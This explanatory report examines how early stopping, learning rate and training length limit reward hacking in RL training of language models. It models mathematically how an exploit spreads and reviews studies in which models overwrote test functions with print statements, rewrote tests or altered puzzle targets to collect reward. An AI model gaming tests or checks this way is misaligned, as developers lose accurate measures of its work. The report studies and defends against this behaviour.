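# Early stopping, training length and learning rate as controls on reward hacking

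## What the three controls are and what they are meant to limit

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a program or a second model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the first model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, so a model can sometimes raise it through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal. This is called **reward hacking**. Because training reinforces whatever scores well, a trick that first appears in one response in a hundred can end up in nearly all of them.

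Three simple controls limit how much a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward: running fewer optimization steps, setting a lower learning rate, and keeping the saved model that does best on an evaluation not used in the reward. They do not fix the flaws themselves. Fixing a known flaw is usually better, but *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of how hacking develops in coding models, gives two reasons why that is not always enough. Closing every loophole in advance gets harder as training environments grow more complex, and penalizing the hacks that a monitor detects may teach a model to hide them.

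### One round of training

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, provide an example simple enough to carry the definitions. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems from the LeetCode website, and deliberately left a hole: the code that a model wrote could overwrite `run_tests()`, the function that checks the code. No prompt told the models to use it. One round of their training went like this:

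1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of 16 problems, 256 in all.
2. The environment runs each solution. It gives 0.5 points if the code compiles and 3 more if the code passes every test.
3. The optimizer works out which way to move the weights so that the better solutions become likelier, and moves them a little in that direction.
4. The updated model starts again at the first stage with another batch of problems.

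One such round is an **optimization step**, and Wu and Tang ran 200 of them. The **learning rate** sets how far the weights move in the third stage. If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the direction that the optimizer computes and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t\, g_t .$$

Wu and Tang used a learning rate of 0.00007. A **checkpoint** is a copy of the model's weights saved during training, so a developer who saves one every ten steps of a 200-step run has twenty models to choose from at the end.

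Most reinforcement learning on language models uses one of two algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between sampling responses and making several updates on them. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the expected reward. It also clips the update, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, from its value at sampling. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network and instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the response's **advantage**, which determines how strongly the update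 raises or lowers that response's probability.

Hacking takes hold under GRPO because each solution is scored relative to the others for the same problem. Suppose that 15 of the 16 solutions to a hard problem compile but fail, scoring 0.5, and that one overwrites the tests and scores 3.5. The average is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.73, so the overwriting solution has an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others has −0.26. A correct solution in its place would have had the same advantage. If all 16 had failed in the same way, every advantage would be zero and the problem would have contributed nothing to the update beyond any separate penalty term. So when a problem is too hard for the model to solve, the exploit may be the only behavior available to reinforce.

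### What to measure

The points in the second stage are the **proxy reward**, the signal the model trains on. In coding this usually comes from unit tests, while in chat it more often comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. By that standard almost every usable reward is misspecified for some outputs, and the practical question is whether training leads the model to produce them.

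A **gold evaluation** is a measure of the intended goal that is kept out of the training signal and is more trustworthy than the proxy, though it may have flaws of its own. Human judgments, hidden tests or a stronger reward model can serve as one. For example, Wu and Tang ran the original tests with write access switched off.

An **exploit** is one specific behaviour that earns proxy reward without serving the goal, such as replacing the checks in `run_tests()` with print statements that cannot fail. The **exploit rate** is the share of sampled responses that use it, and **exploit amplification** is the growth of that share as training reinforces the exploit. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) trained coding models against a leaky evaluator and audited them with a strict one that the known exploits could not fool.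 The paper counted a submission as a hack only if the submission contained a known exploit, passed the leaky evaluator and failed the strict one. All three conditions matter because the exploit's code may never run, the solution may be correct anyway, or the strict evaluator may reject a submission for unrelated reasons. This rule misses exploits that are not on the list of known ones, and some models in the same experiments also hard-coded answers to test cases, which the list did not cover.

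The last quantity is the **KL distance** (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the trained model's output distribution $\pi$ has moved from the starting model's $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

KL distance is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. At 6 nats, a typical response from the trained model is about 400 times more likely under that model than under the original. Sampling 1,000 responses from the original model and keeping the best-scoring one also gives a KL distance of about 6 nats, according to a formula used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Many training set-ups subtract a multiple of the KL distance, called a **KL penalty**, from the objective to keep the model near its starting point.

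### Two courses of failure

Hacking can ruin a run in two rather different ways, and they call for different handling.

In the gradual course, the gold evaluation rises, peaks and then declines while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues measured this curve for reward models. **Overoptimization** is the stretch after the peak. In *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes it as the recurring pattern in training runs on human feedback, where training reward looks healthy throughout and the trouble appears only in other evaluations. The model does improve early on, because responses that score well at first also tend to be good. Further optimization pushes it towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the scores are less reliable, and answers grow longer and more confident without becoming more useful. The decline is an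 accumulation of many slight distortions and can't be traced to a single response, so a developer who stops somewhat late has a somewhat worse model.

In the discrete course, one exploit goes from rare to dominant. Wu and Tang's models tried to overwrite the tests from the first step, but most attempts failed because the rewritten tests still contained checks that the models' solutions could not pass. Between roughly steps 10 and 25, the models went back to trying to solve the problems honestly, but the problems were hard and they had little success. They then rewrote the tests with print statements, and this exploit dominated the rest of training. The pattern held across five random seeds for each model. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems and Llama 78.9%. Without write access, they solved only 1.2% and 1.9%, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for the same models trained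 with the loophole closed.

A developer who evaluated that run every 50 steps would have seen quite different models before and after the change. The useful measure for a run like this is therefore the **onset**, the step at which the exploit rate passes a stated threshold. Deng and colleagues set the threshold at half of the sampled responses and found that onset depends on more than the starting model. It shifted when they changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of samples per problem, and it differed between repeated runs of the same recipe. A model that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach the threshold.

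The score on the gold evaluation may also never peak. Hu and colleagues trained four open-weight models with the exploits described in the system prompt. The pass rate rose under the leaky evaluator but stayed near zero under the strict one, so a rule that stops training when the gold score falls would have had no drop to detect.

KL distance is also a weaker warning sign here. Moving an exploit from 1% of responses to 50%, with everything else about the model's output unchanged, produces a KL distance of only 1.6 nats, and moving it to 99.9% produces 4.6. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, plotted PPO runs against reward models out to 150 nats. A KL limit loose enough for ordinary training of that kind could still let one exploit spread to nearly every response.

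How often each course occurs is not well established. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) classed 67% of hacking patterns as gradual, 24% as sudden and 9% as intermittent. These figures describe how the hacking emerged rather than whether the gold evaluation peaked. They also seem to come from conventional reinforcement learning agents, so they may not carry over to language models. Not every loophole leads to a takeover. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports many variations of training in which models learned to hack "very slowly, if at all" unless a prompt told them to look for hacks.

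### What each control acts on

Adding up the updates of a run gives the weights at any step:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t\, g_t .$$

The length of the run sets $T$, the number of terms in the sum, and the learning rate sets $\eta_t$, the size of each term. Choosing a checkpoint means selecting the partial sum with the best gold evaluation, without changing the run. In Wu and Tang's run, a developer could have ended training at step 20, before the successful exploit took over. They could also have lowered the learning rate so that the same 200 steps moved the weights less, or let the run finish and gone back to an earlier model.

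Learning rate and training length can be set without a gold evaluation, although choosing good values without one is largely guesswork. Early stopping is only as reliable as the evaluation used to choose the checkpoint, and it can't return a model better than the best checkpoint saved.

Taking more steps can partly make up for a lower learning rate, and vice versa, so it helps to track the **summed learning rate**, the total of $\eta_t$ over all steps. Wu and Tang's total is about 0.014, or slightly less after accounting for ten warm-up steps at reduced rates. At the rate of 0.000001 that *DeepSeekMath* used, a run would need about 14,000 steps to reach the same total. Equal totals in different set-ups need not mean equal change, because the directions $g_t$ differ between models, batch sizes and optimizers.

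PPO's clipping also restrains each update, but it is not a substitute for a low learning rate because it measures movement from the most recent model, and that reference point moves along with training. A token whose probability started at 1% and grew by a fifth every round would pass 50% in the 22nd round, without any round exceeding the usual clipping limit.

All three controls limit honest learning as well as reward hacking. An honest solution and an overwritten test earn the same 3.5 points, so with a shorter run or smaller updates the model learns less of both. The controls help when honest improvement comes early and hacking comes late, but they help much less when the exploit is easier to learn.

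### How this differs from early stopping in supervised learning

Early stopping is an old technique in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. It limits overfitting, in which the model memorizes its training examples, so its accuracy keeps rising on those examples but falls on unseen ones. The developer keeps a random sample of the data out of training, tracks accuracy on it, and stops when that accuracy starts to fall. The sample is a sound evaluation because it tests the same task as the training data, with the same kind of answer key. More training data also reduces overfitting, since a larger set is harder to memorize.

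Reward hacking can produce a similar pair of curves from a different cause. Lambert calls it a measurement problem rather than a generalization problem, because the model does get better at the proxy, even on unseen data, while the proxy diverges from the goal. For example, Wu and Tang's 99.9% hack rate comes from the LeetCode test set, so the exploit had generalized very well. A developer who held out some problems but scored them with the same writable `run_tests()` would have seen almost perfect results. Holding out examples is enough in supervised learning, but here the developer needs a separate scoring method that isn't used in training.

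For the same reason, fresh training problems do not fix reward hacking, since the flaw in the scoring affects every new problem too. More data for training the reward model can help, however. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more human-style comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimization, because more comparisons improve the proxy. The difficulty of the problems can also matter. When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini earned enough reward from proper solutions to keep solving the problems that way, and it never returned to overwriting the tests. Llama, which solved fewer of the problems, did return to overwriting them.

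## Estimating how fast an exploit will grow

Knowing roughly when an exploit could take over would help a developer choose how long to train. A simple model of training can estimate this from the exploit rate before training and a growth rate, which has to come from an earlier run. The model also explains why hacking often seems to appear suddenly after many steps with little sign of it. Its predictions are rough, though, and in some trained models the predicted takeover never happens.

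### The growth equation

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in only two ways. It uses the exploit with probability $p$ and gives some other answer with probability $1-p$. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two rewards. In Wu and Tang's environment, $\Delta$ between overwriting the tests and submitting a failed solution was 3.

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. With two options, only the gap $z$ between the logits matters:

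$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p).$$

Policy gradient methods move $z$ in the direction that raises the average reward. That average is $p\Delta$ plus a constant, so with $t$ counting training steps and $\eta$ as the learning rate,

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{d(p\Delta)}{dz} = \eta\Delta\,p(1-p).$$

Multiplying by $dp/dz$ gives the growth of the exploit rate under plain policy gradient:

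$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

GRPO changes this because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the exploit is the only thing that makes rewards differ, that standard deviation is $\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and $\Delta$ cancels. *SPPO* (2026), a paper on training models for long reasoning tasks, works out the resulting advantages for a reward with two values: $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for the higher one and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for the lower. The gap between them is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Putting this gap in place of $\Delta$ gives

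$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)^{3/2}.$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation with the opposite sign for the share of wrong answers when the grader is perfect. The equation also applies to exploits, because the optimizer reinforces whichever answer scores higher, honest or not.

Cutting the reward for an exploit therefore won't necessarily slow its growth under GRPO. If one solution overwrites the test and the other 15 in its group fail, it gets the same advantage whether it scores 3 points more than they do or 0.03.

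Integrating the equation gives the number of steps from a starting rate $p_0$ to 50%:

$$N_{50} = \frac{2(1-2p_0)}{\eta\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}.$$

For rare exploits this is close to $2/(\eta\sqrt{p_0})$, so an exploit that is 100 times rarer takes about ten times as long. Plain policy gradient is much more sensitive to rarity. Its formula is

$$N_{50} = \frac{1}{\eta\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right],$$

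which makes an exploit that is 100 times rarer take nearly 100 times as long.

### Slow start, fast middle

Under the GRPO equation, an exploit used in 50% of responses grows about 127 times faster, in percentage points per step, than one used in 1%. The rare exploit grows slowly because it appears in few samples, so it contributes little to each update, and because a sizeable change in the logit barely changes a probability close to zero. Growth slows again near 100%, where few responses without the exploit remain for comparison.

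Suppose an exploit rate takes 100 steps to rise from 1% to 50%. It reaches 2% at step 30, 5% at step 58 and 10% around step 73, then rises the remaining 40 points in 27 steps. A developer who checked at step 50 would see a rate of about 4% and might reasonably consider the exploit minor.

The learning rate multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation, so changing it stretches or compresses the curve in time without changing its shape. Onset therefore scales with $1/\eta$. Halving the learning rate should double the number of steps an exploit takes to reach 50%.

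In practice, the $\eta$ in these formulas is an effective growth rate that developers have to fit to a run, not just the learning rate in the configuration file. A real update changes millions of weights or more, and the change in $z$ depends on all of them and on the optimizer. The proportionality should still hold when a developer changes only the configured rate, as long as the updates are small enough for the continuous equation to describe them.

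Rad and colleagues also found that the clipping in PPO and GRPO does not change the average growth in this kind of equation, as long as each step is small compared with the clipping limit.

### When honest answers also earn reward

The cancellation of $\Delta$ depends on no honest answer ever earning the full reward. On an easier problem, some honest attempts pass, and the exploit has to compete with them. Rad and colleagues give a more general equation for graders that sometimes accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Applied to an exploit that always passes, alongside honest attempts that pass a share $s$ of the time, it becomes

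$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad q = s+(1-s)p.$$

Here $q$ is the share of all responses that pass, and the square root is the standard deviation of the reward. Honest successes slow the exploit by narrowing its lead over the average honest attempt. They also make the rewards vary more, which shrinks the advantage that GRPO assigns to that lead. From a starting rate of 1%, the exploit takes about $20/\eta$ steps to reach 50% if no honest attempt passes, $57/\eta$ if a fifth pass, and $108/\eta$ if half pass. These figures hold $s$ fixed, but in a real run the model may get better at the task, which would slow the exploit further.

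An exploit that passes less often than honest attempts should become less common during training. This may be why Wu and Tang's models stopped overwriting the tests until they found a way of doing it that reliably passed. Rad and colleagues tested the direction of change by training Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems with deliberately corrupted grades. Accuracy rose when correct solutions were more likely to pass than incorrect ones, and fell when they were less likely to. However, these grading errors were random, whereas a model can learn to trigger the grading error that an exploit relies on.

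If several exploits earn the same reward, the equations predict that the one most common at the start will crowd out the others. So the leading exploit's rate matters most for a forecast, and adding the rates of all the exploits together could make onset look closer than it is.

### A test with planted exploits

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) is a useful check on the formula. The company asked Llama 3.2 1B to write a story about an ancient forest and rewarded one word that the prompt never mentioned. Each run lasted 100 steps, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0001. The prompt gave no other instructions about the story, so differences in reward probably came almost entirely from that word, as the GRPO equation assumes.

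| Rewarded word | Starting rate | Observed steps to 50% | GRPO equation | Plain equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 (fitted) | 11 (fitted) |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 51 | 147 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 62 | 220 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 87 | 421 |

The observed values are from Prime Intellect. The last two columns are this report's own calculations, made by fitting each equation's growth rate to the run on "forgotten" and then applying that rate to the other words. For the GRPO equation, the fitted $\eta$ is about 0.57 per step, thousands of times the configured learning rate.

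The GRPO equation gets the order and rough scale right. It puts onset about 50% too late for "midnight", 15% too late for "ocean" and nearly 40% too late for "copper". Its estimate is too early for "Tuesday", which had reached 47.7% at step 100 and was probably close to the threshold. Prime Intellect describes the pattern differently, finding that each doubling of the starting rate above about 1% saved three to five steps, while below 1% an early search phase took up most of the time.

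Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because Prime Intellect appears to have run each word only once. In Deng and colleagues' coding experiments, even a prediction based on five real runs of a training recipe was off by 24% on average from the median onset of five others.

The starting rates are uncertain too. They all match multiples of 1/640 after rounding, which suggests that Prime Intellect measured them on 640 stories. If so, "Tuesday" turned up once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.004% and 0.9%. The fitted equation would put onset at roughly step 550 for the lower rate and step 37 for the higher one.

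There is also a problem with the mechanism. By default, Prime Intellect's training software subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, according to its documentation page *bring your own algorithms*. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on one of the company's large models, describes the same calculation. If the planted-word runs used the default, the plain equation should have described them, but its predictions are several times too long. The optimizer might explain the difference. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale each update by the recent size of the gradient, which could have a similar effect to GRPO's division.

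Even with the division, the GRPO equation assumes that every group is large enough to reflect the true exploit rate. An example in Prime Intellect's *Advanced Configurations* uses groups of eight. At a rate of 0.16%, only about one such group in 80 would contain the exploit. The other groups would supply no push towards it, so the average push would be about a tenth of what the equation assumes. Larger groups would narrow this gap, which fits Deng and colleagues' observation that more samples per problem make onset earlier. But correcting the equation for small groups would have predicted much later onsets than Prime Intellect observed.

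The square-root pattern is best treated as a rough fit to one set of runs. It is more useful for comparing two similar runs than for predicting onset from first principles.

### Whether rarity offers any protection

Prime Intellect concludes from these results that no level of rarity is safe, because rarity delays a hack but doesn't prevent it. Under the equations, an exploit that starts at any probability above zero eventually takes over. Only an exploit with a probability of exactly zero can never grow, because the model never samples it.

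In a run of fixed length, though, an exploit that would grow slowly may never start growing at all. The rarest word in the experiment appeared about once in every 600 stories. For a much rarer exploit, with a starting rate of one in a million, the fitted equation gives about 3,500 steps to onset. Growth would probably begin even later, because at 128 samples per step the model would produce the exploit only once every 7,800 steps on average. Unless something else raised the rate first, the exploit would almost certainly not appear in a 100-step run.

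However, training can also raise the rate of an exploit indirectly. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday", the rates of nine other words it was tracking changed by more than five percentage points, with "iron" rising by 20. The model seemed to be writing a different kind of story to make room for "Tuesday". Similarly, ordinary learning on a coding task could make a model more likely to edit test files or write special cases, which could make a previously negligible exploit common enough for training to reinforce.

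### The effect of task difficulty

In another set of experiments, Prime Intellect kept "silver" as the planted word and varied the rest of the reward. The model had to write short texts under up to nine constraints, such as avoiding commas or using exactly five sentences. Its reward was a weighted average of a visible part for meeting the constraints and a hidden part for using "silver".

| Visible reward | How it behaved | Steps to 50% |
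|---|---|---|
| Model must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check is enough | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the visible task was impossible and slowest when the model could make steady progress on it. Tasks that were too easy also led to early hacking, because once every response earned the full visible reward, the planted word "silver" was the only way to score higher than the others. Prime Intellect describes this as competition between gradients, in which each update carries a limited amount of information and the planted word has more influence when the model can learn little from the visible task.

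This agrees with the more general equation, in which variation from honest answers dilutes the exploit's advantage. The agreement is only qualitative, because the equation's dilution comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which the default version of the company's software doesn't do. The effect of difficulty was also fairly modest. It changed onset by a factor of two, while the starting rates in the forest experiment changed it by a factor of nine or more.

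Prime Intellect tried to block the exploit by adding a rule against words containing the letter "v", such as "silver", but this had the opposite effect. The rule also excluded many ordinary words, so the visible reward stopped improving sooner and the model turned to "silver" anyway. A penalty for a known exploit can therefore make the exploit start earlier if it makes the real task much harder.

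### What the takeover looks like

Across these runs, Prime Intellect saw the rate of "silver" stay near zero at first, climb to about 50% over roughly 20 steps, and then stay high. At the growth rate fitted to the forest stories, the GRPO equation predicts a rise from about 3% to 50% in 20 steps, which is about as steep as the observed climb.

The variance of the hidden reward within each group peaked within two steps of the takeover in every run where hacking occurred. At that point, "silver" appeared in 34% to 58% of responses. The peak falls there largely because the variance of a reward with two possible values is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50%. The peak gives no advance warning, since the exploit is already in about half of the responses by then. The rise before the peak could be more useful, but a developer can only isolate it if the exploit earns a separate, identifiable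 part of the reward.

### Where the starting rate comes from

The exploit rate depends on the model that enters reinforcement learning, and earlier training can change it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, or it can cheat by changing the puzzle's numbers or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The true answer is easy to check, so the researchers could measure the exploit rate exactly.

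The researchers first trained eight off-the-shelf models with GRPO. Only two learned to hack, and the others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not hacked on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. All of the solutions passed the test, but about 1.2% of them (fewer than 200) did so by cheating. No one had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not find an answer.

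After this fine-tuning, the models still hacked close to 0% of the time, but several learned to exploit the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The larger of these were hacking almost all the time within a few hundred steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, hacked 96.3% of puzzles in the final evaluation. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning this model and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout.

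A separate test used three smaller models and 2,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. The exploit appeared earlier when more of the examples were hacks, as the growth equation would suggest. But in two of the models the exploit rate levelled off well below 100%. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B settled at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. The equation cannot produce such plateaus, because it allows only two outcomes and the one with the higher reward always rises to 100%.

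Some models hardly ever hacked, even after the contaminated fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B's hacking rate stayed close to 0%, although it was trained on the same examples as the models that went on to hack. A measured starting rate near zero is therefore a poor guide to which of these models will be vulnerable. Fine-tuning may have left them with very different probabilities of hacking that are all too small to distinguish with an ordinary sample.

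The form of the exploit also depended on how a model learned to hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned from the contaminated examples, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the puzzle's target. Each model had converged on a single strategy, consistent with the prediction that the leading exploit displaces the others.

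### A case where hacking hardly grew

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had much more trouble getting models to hack. It built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed checker, and hid clues to the exploits in the problem descriptions. It then trained Qwen 3 models, mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions, in many ways. In the run it shows, the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure checkers grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Many of the apparent hacks behind that gap were genuine but buggy attempts to solve the problem that passed a weak set of tests, so actual hacking grew even more slowly.

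EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models do not readily generalize reward hacking from one problem to another. It tested this by fine-tuning models on 13 kinds of exploit and evaluating them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

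Qwen models did hack heavily in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, and Deng and colleagues obtained frequent takeovers in smaller Qwen 3 models. In both studies, a single trick worked on every problem, as the planted words did in Prime Intellect's runs. The growth equation likewise treats the exploit as one behavior that every success reinforces. If 26 exploits appeared equally often and learning one did not help the model learn the others, each would receive about a 26th of the relevant updates. Its effective growth rate would fall in proportion, and an onset expected at step 50 would move to about step 1,300. In practice, some learning carries over, so the delay would be smaller, but it could still exceed the length of most runs.

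### Making an estimate

The following procedure uses the formula mainly to compare a planned run with one that has already taken place.

1. **Sample the starting model.** Use the exact model that will enter reinforcement learning, after any fine-tuning, with the training prompts and sampling temperature. Small changes in the prompt can matter. When Prime Intellect told Llama 3.2 1B not to write about metals or metallic colors, "silver" took over at step 41 instead of step 64. The sample has to be large enough to contain several uses of the exploit, which for rare exploits can mean thousands of responses.

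2. **Measure the exploit rate.** Count responses in which the exploit earns the reward, and record failed attempts separately, since an exploit that does not pay should not grow. It also helps to keep the counts for each problem. An average of 1% could mean that the exploit is equally likely everywhere, or that it appears in half of the responses to one problem in fifty. The equation describes only the first case.

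3. **Estimate onset from a reference run.** Choose an earlier run with a similar model, task and exploit, in which the exploit went from $p_{\text{ref}}$ to 50% in $N_{\text{ref}}$ steps. With $f(p) = 2(1-2p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the estimate is

$$N_{50} \approx N_{\text{ref}}\cdot\frac{f(p_0)}{f(p_{\text{ref}})}\cdot\frac{\eta_{\text{ref}}}{\eta}.$$

For example, suppose the reference exploit started at 7.81% and reached onset after 11 steps, and the new one starts at 1%. The values of $f$ are 6.3 and 19.7, so onset should come after about 34 steps at the same learning rate, or 69 at half that rate.

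If there is no suitable earlier run, the growth rate can be estimated from two measurements in the current one. It is the fall in $f$ divided by the number of steps between the measurements. An exploit that rises from 1% to 2% in 30 steps has a growth rate of $(19.7-13.7)/30 = 0.2$, which leaves about 69 more steps until it reaches 50%. Both percentages must come from large samples, because the estimate is meaningless if the difference between 1% and 2% is due to chance.

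4. **State the error.** For a close match between the two runs, a range from half the estimate to twice the estimate is reasonable. It covers all the planted-word results, assuming that "Tuesday" passed 50% soon after its run ended. For the example above, that means anywhere from step 17 to step 69. When the sample contained only a few uses of the exploit, the range should also include the onsets for the lowest and highest starting rates compatible with the count. With a different model family, a different optimizer or many separate exploits, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, or the exploit might never take off. And because a lower starting rate does not always mean a later onset, a low rate is not a good reason to leave a long run unmonitored.

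## Setting a limit on the number of steps

When a single exploit could take over, the growth equation can suggest a limit. When quality declines gradually instead, the best place to stop is the peak of the gold evaluation, and researchers have fitted curves that describe where this peak occurs. A developer will rarely stop exactly there, so it also helps to know how much quality a run loses by stopping too early or too late.

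### From human ratings to a formula

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) provided early evidence in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They used PPO to train models to summarize Reddit posts, with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. They varied the strength of the KL penalty and asked people to compare each model's summaries with those written by the posts' authors. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse even though the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually, the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

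The team also optimized for ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, by sampling many summaries and keeping the one with the highest score. Quality peaked after less optimization than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. A limit that suits one reward may therefore be far too loose for another.

Tracing such a curve closely would take many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score during training.

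### Where the curve peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL distance. With $R(d)$ as the gain over the starting model, the curve that fitted their PPO runs was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimization pulls it back down. At the peak, the slope is zero:

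$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

Putting $d^*$ back into the formula gives a peak gain of $\beta d^*$.

The same $\alpha$ worked for every proxy size, while $\beta$ got smaller as the proxy got larger. A better reward model therefore moves the peak to a larger KL distance. The size of the model being trained had much less effect on where the peak fell. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from training than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance.

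A developer can estimate the two constants from gold evaluations of a few checkpoints. Dividing the formula by $d$ gives $R/d = \alpha - \beta \ln d$, which is a straight line in $\ln d$. But the estimated peak is very sensitive to small errors, because $d^*$ depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. Suppose the gain is 0.50 at step 100, where $d$ is 2, and 0.75 at step 200, where $d$ is 4. The line through these points puts the peak at $d = 11.8$, or around step 590 if $d$ keeps growing at the same pace. If the second gain were 0.80 instead, the peak would move to $d = 23.5$, or around step 1,180. The estimate only becomes useful once the gold score has started to flatten.

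Fresh data can move the peak as well. Gao and colleagues considered a developer who divides the run into $m$ equal stretches and trains a new reward model on new comparisons for each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the formula becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln m),$$

which puts the peak $m$ times further out. They did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail when $m$ is large.

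### What a misplaced limit costs

Suppose a run stops at $k$ times the peak distance. Substituting $kd^*$ into the formula and dividing by the peak gain gives

$$\frac{R(kd^*)}{R(d^*)} = k\,(1-\ln k).$$

Both constants cancel, so the result applies to any run that follows the curve, even if the constants are unknown. Stopping at half the peak distance keeps 85% of the possible gain. Going twice as far as the peak keeps 61%, and going 2.72 times as far leaves the model no better than at the start.

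To turn this into a step limit, a developer needs to know how $d$ grows during training. In Gao and colleagues' runs, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the step count, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. That would happen if the updates kept pushing the model in the same direction. If they partly cancel out, as in a random walk, KL distance grows more slowly, perhaps in proportion to the step count. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports roughly linear KL growth in some runs that rewarded varied output instead of penalizing distance from the starting model.

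The table applies the formula to both cases.

| Steps, relative to the peak | Gain kept if KL grows with steps squared | Gain kept if KL grows in proportion to steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 98% |
| 2 | 61% | 92% |
| 2.72 | 0% | 82% |
| 4 | below the starting model | 61% |

With quadratic growth, any limit between about 0.6 and 1.5 times the peak step keeps around 90% of the gain or more. Stopping at half the peak step loses 15% of the gain, while stopping at twice the peak step loses 39%. If the estimate of the peak could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, this difference favors a limit somewhat below the estimate, especially since a shorter run also uses less compute.

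### Where the formula may not hold

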